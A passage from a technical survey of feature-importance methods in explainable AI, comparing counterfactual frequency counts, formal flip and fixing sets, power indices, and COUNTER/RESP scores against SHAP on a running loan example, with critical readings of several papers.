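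The documentation's example for a whole dataset uses ten people and a hundred altered records. Four of those records don't change the prediction, but the program counts them anyway. One person's score of 0.1 for type of employment comes entirely from one of those four.

Small differences between applicants can also change the counterfactuals. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) generated sets of counterfactuals for inputs and for slightly altered versions of them. On every dataset, the two sets differed more with DiCE than with the paper's own method. Where DiCE's sets were more diverse, they were often also further from the input.

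Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose people with better incomes nearly always have better savings, and a generator returns only realistic people. It will improve savings whenever it improves income, so savings will score at least as high as income although it adds only 3 points. A generator that changes each feature independently avoids this, but it may return people who couldn't exist. Also, if two columns of the training data are nearly identical, the model itself may rely on either or both, and the frequencies will reflect which it uses.

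Without a *sparsity* penalty, which discourages long lists of changes, counterfactuals may include unnecessary changes. Seven combinations of improvements bring our applicant to at least 60 points, but only three are flip sets. If a generator returned all seven equally often, income would score 6/7, debt and history 5/7, and savings 4/7. A fifth feature that the model ignored completely would score 1/2, because half of the successful combinations would include it. A strict penalty removes the unnecessary changes, but it also removes {debt, history, savings}, so savings gets no credit.

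### Three ways to refine the count

Later methods try to make the count more informative about the model. *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance* (Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues, 2023) checks whether each change was needed. Its method, BoCSoR (Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio), scores features for the model as a whole. It starts from cases near the decision boundary, those with an especially close neighbour on the other side. For each case, it takes several such neighbours, tries evenly spaced points on the straight line to each one, and keeps the closest point that gets the other decision.

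BoCSoR then restores the original values in this counterfactual one feature at a time, and counts a feature only if restoring it alone brings back the original decision. In an irreducible counterfactual, every changed feature passes this test, so the result is the ordinary change frequency. The test makes a difference when the counterfactual contains more changes than it needs. If our applicant improves all four features and reaches 72 points, undoing any one improvement still leaves at least 60, so none of them counts.

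*FLEX* uses its threshold for continuous features to filter out tiny changes. A change in feature $j$ counts only if

$$\frac{|c_{k,j} - x_j|}{\mathrm{range}(X_j)} > \tau_j,$$

where the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values in the training data and the user chooses the threshold $\tau_j$. In a test on loan applications, the credit score changed often but not always by much, so raising the threshold lowered its frequency. *FLEX* also averages the frequencies over groups of similar cases, which it calls regions, as well as over the whole dataset. A feature that seldom changes overall may change often for one kind of applicant.

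*CID* (Counterfactual Importance Distribution) compares successful attempts to change the decision with failed ones. In the paper's experiments, DiCE generates 50 of each for every case. For each numeric feature, the method estimates how the values are distributed among the successes, $p$, and among the failures, $q$. The score is

$$d_1(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(z), q(z))\,dz}{\int \max(p(z), q(z))\,dz}.$$

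It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A feature that changes just as often in failures as in successes therefore scores 0.

The same formula applies to the loan example if we replace the integrals with sums over the two values of each feature. Income is better in six of the seven combinations that succeed and in two of the nine that fail, which include making no change. The sum of the smaller shares is $2/9 + 1/7$, the sum of the larger ones is $6/7 + 7/9$, and the score is 0.78. The table compares the three calculations for a generator that returns every combination equally often.

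| Method | Income | Debt | History | Savings | A feature the model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change frequency | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| BoCSoR's test | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |
| *CID* | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0 |

All three give the same order, but only the last two show that the ignored feature has no effect. BoCSoR's scores are in the ratio 5:3:3:1, as are the applicant's decision-level Shapley values. *FLEX*'s threshold makes no difference here, because a yes-or-no feature always changes by its full range.

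All of the refinements still depend on the generator. If the generator returns only {debt, history, savings}, both BoCSoR's test and *FLEX* give income zero. Alfeo and colleagues acknowledge that sparser counterfactuals could skew their scores towards a few features.

### Tests with a known answer

Agreement with SHAP can't show that a new method is right, because SHAP measures something else and depends on its baseline. A better test would use a case where the researchers already know which features matter. Mothilal and Tan's comparisons didn't use such a case, and neither did those in *FLEX* or *CID*.

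Alfeo and colleagues built artificial data with five informative columns, followed by others that mixed the same information with increasing noise. They trained three kinds of model on it. Scores from both BoCSoR and SHAP tended to fall from the informative columns to the noisy ones, and the two sets of scores correlated positively. BoCSoR took about 1.3 seconds and SHAP about 42.

In a second artificial dataset, the researchers replaced some columns with copies of the most and least important ones. BoCSoR generally gave the informative copies higher scores than SHAP did, which they interpret as robustness to correlation. But the known answer describes how they made the data, which may differ from what the model learned. If a model relies on one copy and barely uses the other, the second should get a low score. Their other test used brain scans with 30,135 columns and no known answer, so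 they could only check whether the top-ranked connections fitted earlier neuroscience findings.

Alfeo and Cimino (2024) ran the most direct test of a change-frequency score in *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*. They adapted BoCSoR to models that predict a number instead of a class. This version pairs records with similar inputs but very different outcomes, then replaces one feature at a time in the first record with the second record's value. The feature counts if the new prediction is closer to the second record's prediction than to the first's original one.

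They compared it with DiCE's scores on artificial data and on measurements from a company that makes tissue-paper machines. For the factory data, experts had marked three of the ten features as important for the paper's bulkiness: the thickness and weight of the raw paper, and the number of layers. Both models were decision trees, which have a built-in importance score based on how much each feature's splits improve the predictions.

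| Test | BoCSoR | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: share of features in the correct group, important or unimportant | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Artificial data: rank correlation with the tree's own scores | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Factory data: share of features in the correct group | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Factory data: rank correlation with the tree's own scores | 0.73 | 0.23 |

On the factory data, neither method did much better than chance. Choosing three of the ten features at random would put 58% of all ten in the correct group on average. DiCE scored exactly that, and BoCSoR scored only slightly higher. On the artificial data, where five of the fifteen features are important, chance would give about 56%, so both methods did well.

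The comparison with the tree's own scores is more informative, because those scores describe the model instead of the experts' expectations. BoCSoR has a clear lead in this comparison on the factory data. But Alfeo and Cimino tuned their own method's settings by hand and limited DiCE to the same number of samples, so the test may have favoured BoCSoR.

*FLEX* used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 severe traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. Driving experience changed most often, in 34% of the counterfactuals, followed by the cause of the accident and the type of junction. SHAP ranked the same three features highest, but in a different order. On the loan applications, the two methods gave the same top three features in the same order, with the credit score far ahead at 0.76.

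The regional results are less certain, partly because each region contained only five accidents. The correlation between regional and overall frequencies was 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced ones, which the paper takes as evidence that explanations vary by region. With only nine features, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and some of the regional variation may be due to chance.

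The paper also reports that 42% of the counterfactuals for experienced drivers changed the driver's level of experience. It suggests overconfidence as a possible reason and proposes retesting drivers some years after they get their licence. But these drivers were already in the top category, with more than ten years' experience, so the generator could hardly change the feature without lowering it. The percentage measures how often counterfactuals for this model changed the feature, and it is poor evidence about what makes real accidents severe.

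*CID* used data on diabetes and heart disease. Its top four features for the diabetes data overlapped with those of DiCE, SHAP and LIME by 46% to 57%. That dataset has eight features, so two random rankings would share half of their top four on average. The paper calls this disagreement complementary, but an overlap at the level of chance could equally mean *CID*'s ranking is very noisy. When the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times for one case from each dataset, *CID*'s scores varied more than DiCE's.

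Because the correct ranking isn't known, the paper replaces the top-ranked features with their average values, one after another, and measures how far the predicted probability falls. A larger average fall is better. On the diabetes data, *CID* scored 0.54 and the other methods at most 0.13. On the heart data, *CID* and LIME were about equal at 1.8. An average fall in probability can't exceed 1, so the paper must have used a different scale or formula from the one it gives.

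*CID*'s lead on the diabetes data also depends on the generator. When the researchers replaced DiCE's random search with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many rounds, *CID*'s score fell from 0.54 to 0.12, about the same as SHAP's. The top four features from the two generators overlapped by 16%. That is well below the overlap expected by chance with eight features, so either the generators systematically produce different top features or the researchers calculated this overlap in another way.

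## Scoring features by the smallest sets that flip or fix a decision

A generator returns only some of the possible counterfactuals, and change frequencies depend on which ones. For our loan applicant, we already have the complete list of flip sets: {income, debt}, {income, history} and {debt, history, savings}. Researchers in formal explainability, who use automated reasoning to prove facts about a model instead of sampling it, also work from complete lists. But they usually count *fixing sets*, the smallest sets of features whose current values guarantee the decision. Counting fixing sets can rank the same features differently than counting flip sets does.

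### Flip sets and fixing sets

Let $C$ be the decision, $x$ the factual and $z$ any possible input. A set $X$ of features guarantees the decision if

$$\text{for every } z:\quad z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X \;\Rightarrow\; C(z) = C(x).$$

A set $Y$ can flip the decision if

$$\text{for some } z:\quad z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y \;\text{ and }\; C(z) \neq C(x).$$

Holding the features in a fixing set at their current values guarantees the decision, and changing the features in a flip set can flip it. As before, "smallest" means only that a set would lose this property if we dropped any of its features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) treats a fixing set as an answer to "Why?" and a flip set as an answer to "Why not?"

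In the loan example, {income, savings} is a fixing set. If both keep their worse values, better credit history and lower debt can bring the applicant to only 57 points. Neither feature is enough alone. With only income fixed, the other three improvements reach 60, and with only savings fixed, income and debt reach 60. The same check on every other set leaves four fixing sets:

- {income, debt}
- {income, history}
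- {income, savings}
- {debt, history}

Each family determines the other. Every fixing set shares a feature with every flip set. Otherwise, we could change the flip set to get an approval even though the unchanged fixing set guarantees a refusal. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flip set guarantees the decision, because holding it fixed leaves no whole flip set free to change. The fixing sets are therefore exactly the smallest sets that share a feature with every flip set, and the same is true with the two families swapped. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, trace this *minimal hitting set duality* to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

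### Three indices

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a lender with three routes to approval: being over 20 and borrowing for education, a credit score above 700, or a bank balance above 50,000. An applicant who qualifies by every route has three fixing sets, {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who saw only the first couldn't tell that the credit score mattered at all, and for larger models the full list can be too long to read. The paper therefore turns the list into scores. If $M_i$ is the collection of fixing sets that contain feature $i$, the three indices are

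$$\text{Holler-Packel: } |M_i|, \qquad \text{Deegan-Packel: } \sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}, \qquad \text{responsibility: } \max_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

The first index, Holler-Packel, counts the sets that contain the feature. The second also counts them but gives less weight to larger sets. The third uses only the smallest set that contains the feature, as Bertossi's responsibility score does with flip sets, and gives zero to a feature that belongs to no set. In the paper's example, Holler-Packel gives all four features a score of 1. The other two indices give 1 to credit score and bank balance and one half to age and purpose.

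Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) independently arrived at the first two indices in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*. Their *formal feature attribution* is the share of fixing sets that contain the feature. They added a weighted version because a feature found in many two-feature sets arguably matters more than one found in equally many ten-feature sets. Dividing by the number of sets doesn't change the ranking for a given decision.

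Biradar and colleagues show that each index is the only one to satisfy a particular list of axioms. All three lists include symmetry, which means that renumbering the features doesn't affect their scores, and a null-feature rule, which gives zero to a feature in no fixing set. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel also satisfy *minimal monotonicity*, which means that a feature's score can't fall if it gains fixing sets and loses none, and stays the same if its sets do. The two differ in that Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of fixing sets, while Holler-Packel scores add up to the sum of all the features' counts.

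Responsibility has a different list of axioms. Its monotonicity axiom depends on the size of the feature's smallest set, and a feature whose only fixing set contains just that feature must get a score of 1. Under the contraction axiom, merging several features into one can't produce a score higher than the sum of their separate scores.

The axioms show how the indices differ but give little reason to prefer one. Holler-Packel's axiom about the total is nearly circular, since that total is itself a sum of Holler-Packel scores. A more useful result is that no index can satisfy symmetry, the null-feature rule and minimal monotonicity while always adding up to 1. If {A} is the only fixing set, A must score 1. If {B} is then added as a second fixing set, A's own sets haven't changed, so A still scores 1, and by symmetry B does too, which makes the total 2.

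### The ranking depends on which family we count

Biradar and colleagues define the indices on fixing sets and leave flip sets to future work. The flip-set rows in this table therefore extend their method.

| Index | Sets counted | Income | Debt | History | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | Flip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel | Fixing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | Flip | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
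| Deegan-Packel | Fixing | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | Flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | Fixing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A plain count ties income with debt and history when it uses flip sets, but puts income first when it uses fixing sets. Deegan-Packel puts income first in both cases, because one of the two flip sets containing debt has three members, as does one of the two containing history. Responsibility gives savings and income the same score when it uses fixing sets, since all four fixing sets have two members.

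The top feature can also change. Létoffé and colleagues consider a model that gives a positive decision if feature 1 is on and either feature 2 is on or features 3 and 4 both are. When all four are on, the fixing sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and the flip sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Feature 1 is in both fixing sets, so counting fixing sets ranks it first. But it is in only one flip set, while feature 2 is in two, so counting flip sets ranks feature 2 first and ties feature 1 with features 3 and 4.

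This is a serious problem for counting flip sets, because switching off feature 1 alone reverses the decision. No flip set can contain another, so a feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to exactly one flip set. By duality, it also belongs to every fixing set. Weighting the sets by size only partly helps, since Deegan-Packel applied to these flip sets gives features 1 and 2 the same score.

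Counting fixing sets has the opposite weakness. In another of the paper's examples, the fixing sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 alone guarantees the decision, but it appears in only one set, while features 2 to 5 each appear in two. Counting flip sets ranks feature 1 first, because it belongs to all five of them and every other feature belongs to only one.

Responsibility ranks features badly when one small set outweighs many slightly larger ones. Létoffé and colleagues give a case with the fixing set {1, 8} and ten sets of three features, all containing feature 2. Responsibility ranks features 1 and 8 above feature 2, which seems wrong. The Banzhaf value ranks feature 2 above feature 1, with scores of about 0.61 and 0.30.

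Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley value is the same for both families, and so is its Banzhaf value, so using either value avoids the choice of family. They give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose adding a feature to a set makes the set a guarantee. Before the addition, the features outside the set could flip the decision, and afterwards the remaining ones can't. Adding the same feature to those remaining ones therefore makes them able to flip the decision.

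This explains why our applicant's Shapley values stayed the same when the lender lowered the threshold from 60 to 55, since the sets that fix the decision at a threshold of 60 are the same sets that flip it at 55.

A complete list of flip sets is enough to rank the features, because it determines which larger sets can flip the decision, and therefore the Shapley values. This version of the Shapley value also corrects the scores for one of the three small models from Fernández-Loría and colleagues. Under $\hat{Y}_3$, $A_3$ previously scored zero even though $\{A_3\}$ is a flip set. Each of the three features now gets one third. The new version still gives $\hat{Y}_1$ and $\hat{Y}_2$ the same scores.

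### Features that belong to no set

Duality also means that a feature in no flip set is in no fixing set. Researchers in formal explainability call such a feature *irrelevant* to the decision, but SHAP can still give it a non-zero score. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey show this with a simplified census model made of three small decision trees. The model predicts that one person earns less than $50,000, and the fixing sets for that prediction are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education gets a formal attribution of 1, and the other two features get one half. LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to relationship status, which is in neither set, and neither ranked education first.

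Part of the reason is that SHAP usually explains the model's score, and a feature can add to the score without ever affecting the decision, as $A_3$ did under $\hat{Y}_1$.

Applying SHAP to the decision doesn't solve the problem, however. Take the applicant who already has the better income and is refused with 52 points. The flip sets are {debt} and {history}, so the only fixing set is {debt, history}. Income is irrelevant because the lender refuses the application whatever the income when those two are at their worse values. But SHAP applied to approval, with past applicants as the baseline, gives +0.33 for income, −0.32 for history, −0.26 for debt and −0.03 for savings, so income ranks first by absolute size.

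SHAP gets this result because it works with averages. With nothing revealed, the chance of approval is 28%, the share of past applicants who would get the loan. Revealing the better income raises it to 80%, and SHAP counts that rise toward income's score even though this applicant's debt and history rule out a loan. An earlier fix that Létoffé and colleagues discuss replaces the model's output with 1 when the decision matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise. That makes the scores independent of how the classes are numbered, but irrelevant features can still get non-zero scores. For this applicant, it would only reverse the signs of the four scores.

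They solve this by replacing the average with a yes-or-no test of whether a set of features guarantees the decision. Debt and history then score one half each, and income and savings score zero. They hold that irrelevant features must score zero. That is reasonable for someone asking what led to the refusal, but income's zero score doesn't show how close the better income brought this applicant to approval.

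### Features that depend on one another

Both kinds of set are defined over every combination of feature values, including some that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant fixing sets. They propose definitions that account for these constraints, based on which inputs each explanation covers.

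Even one constraint can reorder the loan ranking. Suppose nobody has the better income without also having better savings. Poor savings then rule out the better income too, leaving at most 57 points, so {savings} alone becomes a fixing set. The others are {income, debt}, {income, history} and {debt, history}. Income, debt and history each appear in two fixing sets and savings in only one, so income loses its lead and savings comes last. But each flip set now consists of savings and two of the other features, so savings appears in all three flip sets and the other features in two each. The Shapley values give the same order as the flip sets, with one half for savings and one sixth for each of the others.

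Savings ranks first, although it adds only 3 points, because every realistic way to get a loan includes it. A program without the constraint would still rank it last.

### Models built to deceive

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on models designed to hide discrimination, following an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. One such model makes predictions about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. It uses race alone when an input looks like real data, and two made-up features unrelated to race when it doesn't. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs that often look unrealistic, so many of the predictions they analyze come from the part of the model that ignores race. The researchers built one version to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP, then recorded how often each method ranked race first.

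| Method | Model built to fool LIME | Model built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted method | 0% | 41.6% |
| Responsibility | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Holler-Packel | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| Deegan-Packel | 84.5% | 86.7% |

The table counts ties for first place, which inflates the responsibility index's results. That index also ranked each of the made-up features first in about 60% of cases, compared with about 15% for the other two indices. On German credit data, where the hidden feature was gender, all three indices always ranked gender first, while LIME never did.

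These are good results for detecting hidden use of race or gender, but the attacks target LIME and SHAP, and nobody in this experiment tried to design a model to fool the indices. The indices also need a logical description of the whole model, which an outside auditor may not have, while LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs.

### The cost of a complete list

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey use an algorithm that finds flip sets and fixing sets together. In each round, it picks a smallest set that shares a feature with every fixing set found so far. An automated reasoner then checks whether changing those features could flip the decision. If so, the set is a flip set. If not, the remaining features guarantee the decision, and the algorithm drops the unneeded ones until it has a new fixing set.

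For our applicant, the first proposal is the empty set. Changing no features doesn't flip the decision, so all four features together guarantee the refusal. Dropping income and then savings leaves {debt, history}. The second proposal could be {history}, which also doesn't flip the decision and leads to {income, savings}. The third could be {income, history}, which is a flip set. Each round finds one new set, so the search takes seven rounds.

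A user can stop the search early and estimate the scores from the sets found so far. The researchers observed that searching for flip sets gives good estimates soonest, because it collects many varied fixing sets along the way. Estimates are necessary because exact scores can be very hard to compute. For some kinds of model, even deciding whether a feature's score is above zero is harder than any problem in NP, under standard assumptions.

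Flip sets can be easier to list than fixing sets, but Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that calculating the fixing-set scores from them is intractable in general, even if every flip set has just two members. In that case, each feature can be drawn as a point and each flip set as a line between two points, and a fixing set is a smallest group of points that touches every line. Counting such groups is #P-complete, which is usually stronger evidence of difficulty than being NP-hard, and they show that computing the scores is at least as hard. Their method starts by looking for flip sets and switches to looking for fixing sets directly once the first search stops producing new fixing sets as by-products.

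*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies formal feature attribution to finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, and calls the attribution an unbiased measure of each feature's influence. That claim is too strong, because the ranking can change if we count flip sets.

### What a single set can guarantee

A set of features is a flip set if some new values of those features flip the decision, even if others don't. In Amgoud and Cooper's outing example, on a freezing day the classifier picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. {Temperature} is a flip set because a hot day would change the decision to the beach, though a mild day would still mean the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper argue that a flip set is of no use to a person without the new values.

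Their 2026 paper uses nine axioms to examine what a counterfactual explainer can guarantee. One impossibility theorem rules out an explainer that always meets three conditions: it returns an answer, builds that answer from the input's own values, and guarantees that every possible change to those values alters the decision. The reader on a freezing day shows why, since no feature or pair of features meets the third condition.

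The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Some identify current values that would have to change, and others give new values that would change the outcome. Both groups include types for single cases and types for a whole class. Nearly all existing explainers produce the least strict type, which gives new values that change the outcome if everything else stays the same. At least one counterfactual of this type always exists, which isn't true of the stricter types for single cases.

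Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a stronger guarantee by adding to a flip set the new values and a list of other features that must stay the same. The decision is then guaranteed to change, whatever values the remaining features take. For the applicant with 52 points, the explanation could be "lower your debt and keep your income", with history and savings free to vary. This partly addresses the problem Barocas and colleagues raised about the applicant who reset their length of employment by changing jobs. If the approval depended on length of employment, that feature would be on the list of those that must stay the same.

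To build such an explanation, the program finds a flip set and an input with those features changed that gets a new decision. It then finds a fixing set for that input's new decision that includes all the changed features, and the paper proves that one always exists. The other features in this fixing set are the ones that must stay the same.

The researchers tried this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. Every search finished within the five-minute limit, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. For the tree ensembles, an explanation changed 2.0 features on average and required 8.2 others to stay the same. The remaining 58% of features could vary freely, compared with only 17% for the networks. DiCE was faster on the tree ensembles, but in 87% of cases the formal method changed no more features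 than DiCE.

Listing all the counterfactuals with the fewest changed features was much harder than finding one explanation, and 428 of the 3,755 searches on tree ensembles ran out of time. The completed lists had a median of 19 entries, and the longest had 17,697. The entries are inputs, and several can share one flip set, so the lists don't directly measure how much computation the indices need.

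The results are relevant to whether to count flip sets or fixing sets. In at least half of the predictions, the flip set that the program found contained only one feature. Counting flip sets would give that feature the lowest possible non-zero score, while counting fixing sets would give it the highest possible score.

Fixing sets tend to be longer, averaging 9 features for the tree ensembles and 20 for the networks, so there is more to gain from finding one with the fewest features. Finding one is intractable for general neural networks but much easier for *neural additive models*, which process each feature separately and add up the results. Our loan model has the same additive form. To find a smallest fixing set, we can free the features worth the fewest points as long as the refusal remains certain. Freeing savings and debt could add 11 points, which is too few for approval, but freeing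 history as well could add the 20 points needed, so we keep income and history fixed and the set is {income, history}.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that when features in such models interact, the problem becomes as hard as for general networks, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. They also find two ways to avoid this difficulty. The first applies when the interactions are sparse and the features therefore fall into small separate groups. An algorithm can then treat each group as a unit and still find a set with the fewest possible features.

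The other way is to use a stricter test, which lets a free feature take different values in different parts of the model at the same time. In the paper's example, a feature appears in two terms of a sum. The terms are −2 and 3 if it is off, and 3 and −2 if it is on, so the total is always 1. The stricter test adds the lowest value of each term, gets −4, and rejects a sufficient set. Any set that passes is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

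The researchers compared both approaches with two methods that drop features one at a time. With sparse interactions, the researchers' sets were the smallest on all nine datasets and the fastest to compute on seven. On the German credit data, these sets contained 31% of the features on average, compared with 66% and 55% for the other methods. With the stricter test, the researchers' sets were the smallest on only four datasets. The sets in these comparisons guarantee the decision only for inputs close to the factual, so they may be smaller than fixing sets as defined above.

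Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel need the whole list of sets, but one smallest set is enough to give the responsibility score of its own members. If the set has $k$ features, each gets $1/k$, and no feature can score higher for that decision.

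## Scoring features by the chance that changing them flips the decision

A feature's responsibility depends on how many other features must change with it to flip the decision, but ignores how rarely changing the feature itself would work. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses Alice a loan. Among millions of past customers, a clerk finds one who got the loan and matched Alice in everything except birthplace, which was Luxembourg. Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg is therefore a valid counterfactual, and birthplace has responsibility 1. But birthplace is a poor explanation, because the bank also refused nearly everyone else who differed from Alice only in birthplace.

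### COUNTER and RESP

Their remedy is to average over the values a feature could take. Let $L(x)$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and let $V$ be a value of feature $i$ drawn at random from the population. The COUNTER score is

$$\text{COUNTER}(x, i) = L(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x[i := V])\bigr].$$

For a refused applicant, this is the chance that changing feature $i$ to a random value from the population brings approval while everything else stays the same. For Alice's birthplace, the chance is tiny. The responsiveness score of Cheon and colleagues is similar, but it samples from the changes the applicant can make.

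If no single change is enough, every COUNTER score is zero. RESP, the generalised responsibility score mentioned earlier, then makes some other changes first. It gives a group $\Gamma$ of other features new values, which must leave the refusal in place, and only then varies feature $i$. If $x'$ is the applicant after those first changes,

$$\text{RESP}(x, i) = \frac{L(x') - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x'[i := V])\bigr]}{1 + |\Gamma|}.$$

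$\Gamma$ is the smallest group that gives a score above zero. If several choices of that size do, RESP takes the highest score.

No single change gets our loan applicant approved, so all four COUNTER scores are 0. To score debt, RESP first improves income and then draws debt values at random. Half of these draws lead to approval, so the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The last column of the table gives the SHAP values for the refusal, with past applicants as the baseline.

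| Feature | Changed first | Chance that a random value then flips the decision | RESP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Income | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.0825 |
| Debt | Income | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0725 |
| Savings | Debt and history | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.0425 |
| Income | Debt or history | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0825 |

Income is worth the most points, but RESP ranks it last. SHAP ranks it tied for first with history for the same refusal and population.

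Bertossi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of score share one component. SHAP averages the effect of revealing a feature over all orders, and we can sort those orders into layers by how many features come earlier. When feature $i$ comes last, every other feature already has the applicant's value, so revealing $i$ changes the expected decision by exactly its COUNTER score. A feature comes last in $1/n$ of the orders, so

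$$\text{COUNTER}(x, i) = n \cdot \phi_i^{(n-1)},$$

where $\phi_i^{(n-1)}$ is the part of the SHAP value that comes from orders in which $n-1$ features precede $i$. For our applicant this layer is zero for all four features. Their SHAP values come entirely from the other layers, in which at least two features still vary.

RESP can also give a positive score to a feature that belongs to no flip set, and so to no irreducible counterfactual. For example, the applicant with 52 points has the flip sets {debt} and {history}. RESP allows income to be worsened while debt and history are both improved, which gives 57 points, still a refusal. Improving savings would then bring approval, so savings scores 0.5/4 = 0.125.

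### Whether rarity should count against a feature

Income ranks last because only 20% of past applicants have the better value. If 70% had it, income would score 0.35 and rank first, even though the model and the applicant would be the same.

In the Luxembourg case, most random draws give Alice a new birthplace that doesn't help. Here, most random draws of income give our applicant the income they already have, and the one alternative always works once debt or history has improved. If we drew only from values that differ from the applicant's own, income, debt and history would each score 1/2 and savings 1/3, which are the plain responsibility scores. The difference between the income and history scores therefore comes entirely from how many other people have the better value of each.

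RESP also counts rarity inconsistently. History scores 0.30 because the calculation first gives the applicant the better income without counting how rare it is. Income scores 0.10 because the calculation first gives the applicant the better history, which is common, and then counts the rarity of the better income. Yet both scores describe the same two changes, and 12% of past applicants have both better values regardless of which change comes first.

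The rarity of the new value matters to someone who wants to know how they differ from other applicants. But it's a poor basis for advice, because a value that few people have may be easy for this applicant to reach. For ranking features by how much the model uses them, it seems better to leave rarity out of the score and report it separately.

### A comparison with a purpose-built explanation

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP and SHAP with an explanation designed for one particular credit-risk model. The data, from a public FICO challenge, has 23 features. The model sorts these into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent credit inquiries, estimates a risk for each group, and combines the ten risks. The purpose-built explanation uses these inner workings to pick the two groups that add most to the applicant's risk, and then up to two features from each. RESP and SHAP use only the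 model's outputs.

The model classed 1,020 test applicants as high risk. RESP had no score for 101 of them, because the researchers allowed at most one other feature to be changed before the one being scored. For each pair of methods, they then measured the overlap between the two lists of top four features by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

| Methods compared | Average overlap |
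|---|---|
| Purpose-built explanation and RESP | 0.276 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |
| Purpose-built explanation and SHAP | 0.213 |

Two random sets of four features out of 23 would have an average overlap of about 0.11, so all three pairs overlap more than expected by chance. But two lists of four features have an overlap of 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two. The paper's claim that RESP is "very close" to the purpose-built explanation is too strong.

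One applicant's case shows a reason for the disagreement. The purpose-built explanation lists two delinquency features first and an external risk estimate third. Raising the risk estimate from 61 to 81 would flip the decision, while no change to either delinquency feature alone would do so. The purpose-built method scores features only by how much risk their current values add, not by whether other values would add less. So its disagreement with RESP doesn't show that RESP is wrong.

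The comparison between RESP and SHAP also mixes the difference between the scores with a difference between the populations used to compute them. For RESP, the researchers drew each feature independently. For SHAP, they used only the actual records, because they proved that exact SHAP values are intractable in general when features are drawn independently. RESP works poorly on actual records because it needs ones that match the applicant in almost every feature, and real data rarely contains them. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 records, the paper's bound gives a random applicant at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having any RESP score that needs eight or fewer other changes.

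The choice of population affected the rankings. RESP and the purpose-built explanation both ranked the time since the most recent credit inquiry first more often than any other feature, but SHAP never ranked it first. The researchers attribute this difference to the actual records, in which good and bad outcomes were about equally common at each value of that feature. They expect a more realistic population model to remove the difference.

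### Necessity and sufficiency

COUNTER measures *necessity* by varying one feature while holding the rest fixed. The reverse test measures *sufficiency* by holding one feature fixed, varying the rest and counting how often the decision stays the same. For our applicant, the necessity of every feature is zero. If we hold only credit history at its worse value and draw the other features from past applicants, 90% of the draws end in refusal. The refusal rate is 88% for debt, 85% for income and 84% for savings, compared with 72% when we hold nothing fixed.

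In these terms, Mothilal and Tan hold that counterfactuals measure necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency. Neither half of this holds exactly.

Our applicant has three irreducible counterfactuals even though no single feature has any necessity. The necessity belongs to the pair {income, debt}, and counting how often income changes across counterfactuals doesn't measure income's own necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes a counterfactual as the smallest change that is *sufficient* for the other decision. This is compatible with describing the pair as necessary, because in the causal definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a factor is necessary for an outcome to the extent that its opposite is sufficient for the opposite outcome.

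As for attributions, Watson and colleagues prove that the quantity SHAP computes for each group of features is the group's sufficiency. A Shapley value is then the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the groups it joins. But the last of those increases is the feature's COUNTER score, which measures necessity. With only two features, the calculation has just two layers:

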